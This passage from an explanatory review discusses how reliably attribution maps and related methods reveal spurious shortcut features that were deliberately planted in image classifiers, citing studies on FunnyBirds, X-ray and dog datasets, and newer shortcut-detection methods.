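Removing one part at a time, like covering single patches, can miss redundant evidence. Redundancy is likely here because tails and wings alone allow 54 combinations and there are only 50 species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately. One could test for redundancy by removing parts in pairs, since the network has already trained on birds with several parts missing.

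The background objects are random, and almost all the networks learned to ignore them. FunnyBirds therefore can't show whether a map would reveal that a network relies on the background.

### Finding a feature nobody mentioned

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can remove the watermark and check whether the output changes. Attribution maps would be most useful when the developer has no such suspicion. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

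They tested directly whether each network relied on the planted feature by adding it to images of other classes. A network counted as spurious if this changed its prediction to the class linked to the feature more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

When the tag was visible, maps from the spurious networks highlighted it, but so did maps from the normal networks. The table shows the maps' similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

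| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the spurious networks scored higher with every method. On the dog images, the differences were small, and with plain gradients the normal network scored higher. A developer who trusted these maps could wrongly conclude that a sound network relies on the tag. The maps didn't reliably reveal the blurred background even to someone who knew about it.

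Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only one of the two groups that the network might rely on spurious features. The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept defined with example images.

| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
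|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about possible spurious features, those with maps gave the spurious network a median rating of 3 and those without gave it 4, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer needs a clearer warning. Telling people about possible spurious features didn't lower the median for those with maps. Only the people who had been told and also had TCAV scores rejected the network. TCAV can test for a tag only if someone has thought to define "tag" as a concept.

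Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues responded in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that maps contain more information than people can see. For each planted feature, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single map whether the network was spurious. On new networks, it was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise. For images of the linked class without the planted feature, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

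This shows that the maps differ even where people might see nothing unusual. But the classifier was trained on labelled maps from 140 networks, half of which had the same kind of planted feature. A developer who has one network and doesn't suspect a planted feature has no such set of maps to train on. The reply's criticism of SSIM is stronger. In a test of the measure, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map. This makes the similarity scores in the earlier study hard to interpret, though it doesn't affect the ratings people gave.

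More recent experiments also depend on knowing where to look. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. Its accuracy was 98% on marked photographs and 63% on clean ones. On marked photographs, plain gradient maps peaked at the square in 96% of cases and Grad-CAM in 100%. On clean photographs, the two methods still peaked in that corner in 56% and 92% of cases, respectively. The square's brightness can't explain those peaks, since the square wasn't there, so the finding about logos doesn't extend to every method. But a developer who didn't know about the square would see only a peak in an empty corner. The textbook concludes that such tools can reveal a shortcut "only if you know to check".

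Attribution maps are less helpful when the informative feature has no fixed place and is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and then classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the patch because it wasn't in that photograph. The paper's own method, which traces the prediction back to regions of influential training images, highlighted the patch in those images.

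Other recent methods look for patterns across many maps, so a person doesn't have to spot the feature in a single image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the attribution within named segments, such as "grass", and reports finding shortcuts that occur in only a small share of images or barely affect accuracy. This method could miss a blur or a change in lighting, because neither has its own segment. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* divides every image into blocks, ranks them by attribution and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three networks. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps with similar spatial patterns, then intervenes on the highlighted regions inside the network to see whether its performance changes. The intervention matters most, because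 averaging or grouping maps doesn't correct an attribution method that favours bright pixels.

### How far the results carry over to photographs

Failures on synthetic images generalise better than successes. If a method gives attribution to an uninformative logo, the claim that it highlights only informative features is false. Successes are harder to generalise because planted features tend to stand out. Clark and colleagues warn that a method biased towards conspicuous structures will look accurate whenever the informative feature is also conspicuous, as with artificial lesions in medical scans. A slightly different pattern on a tern's wing would be a harder test.

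Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic versions of FunnyBirds, with real backgrounds and textured parts, and found that their results hardly changed. They think their findings carry over well to real images, but still recommend testing methods on photographs too. The parts of the more realistic birds were still chosen independently, whereas the heads, wings and tails of real species go together. A network trained on real species therefore has more ways to use one part as a clue to another, as many of the concept networks did with the head. For this reason, the correlations in the FunnyBirds table are not estimates of how accurate the same methods would be on CUB.

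Parts are also harder to remove from photographs. A generative model can paint over a beak with plausible background, but it may leave traces that affect the network's output. Training the network on such edited photographs would make them less unusual as inputs, but would also change the network that the researcher wanted to study.
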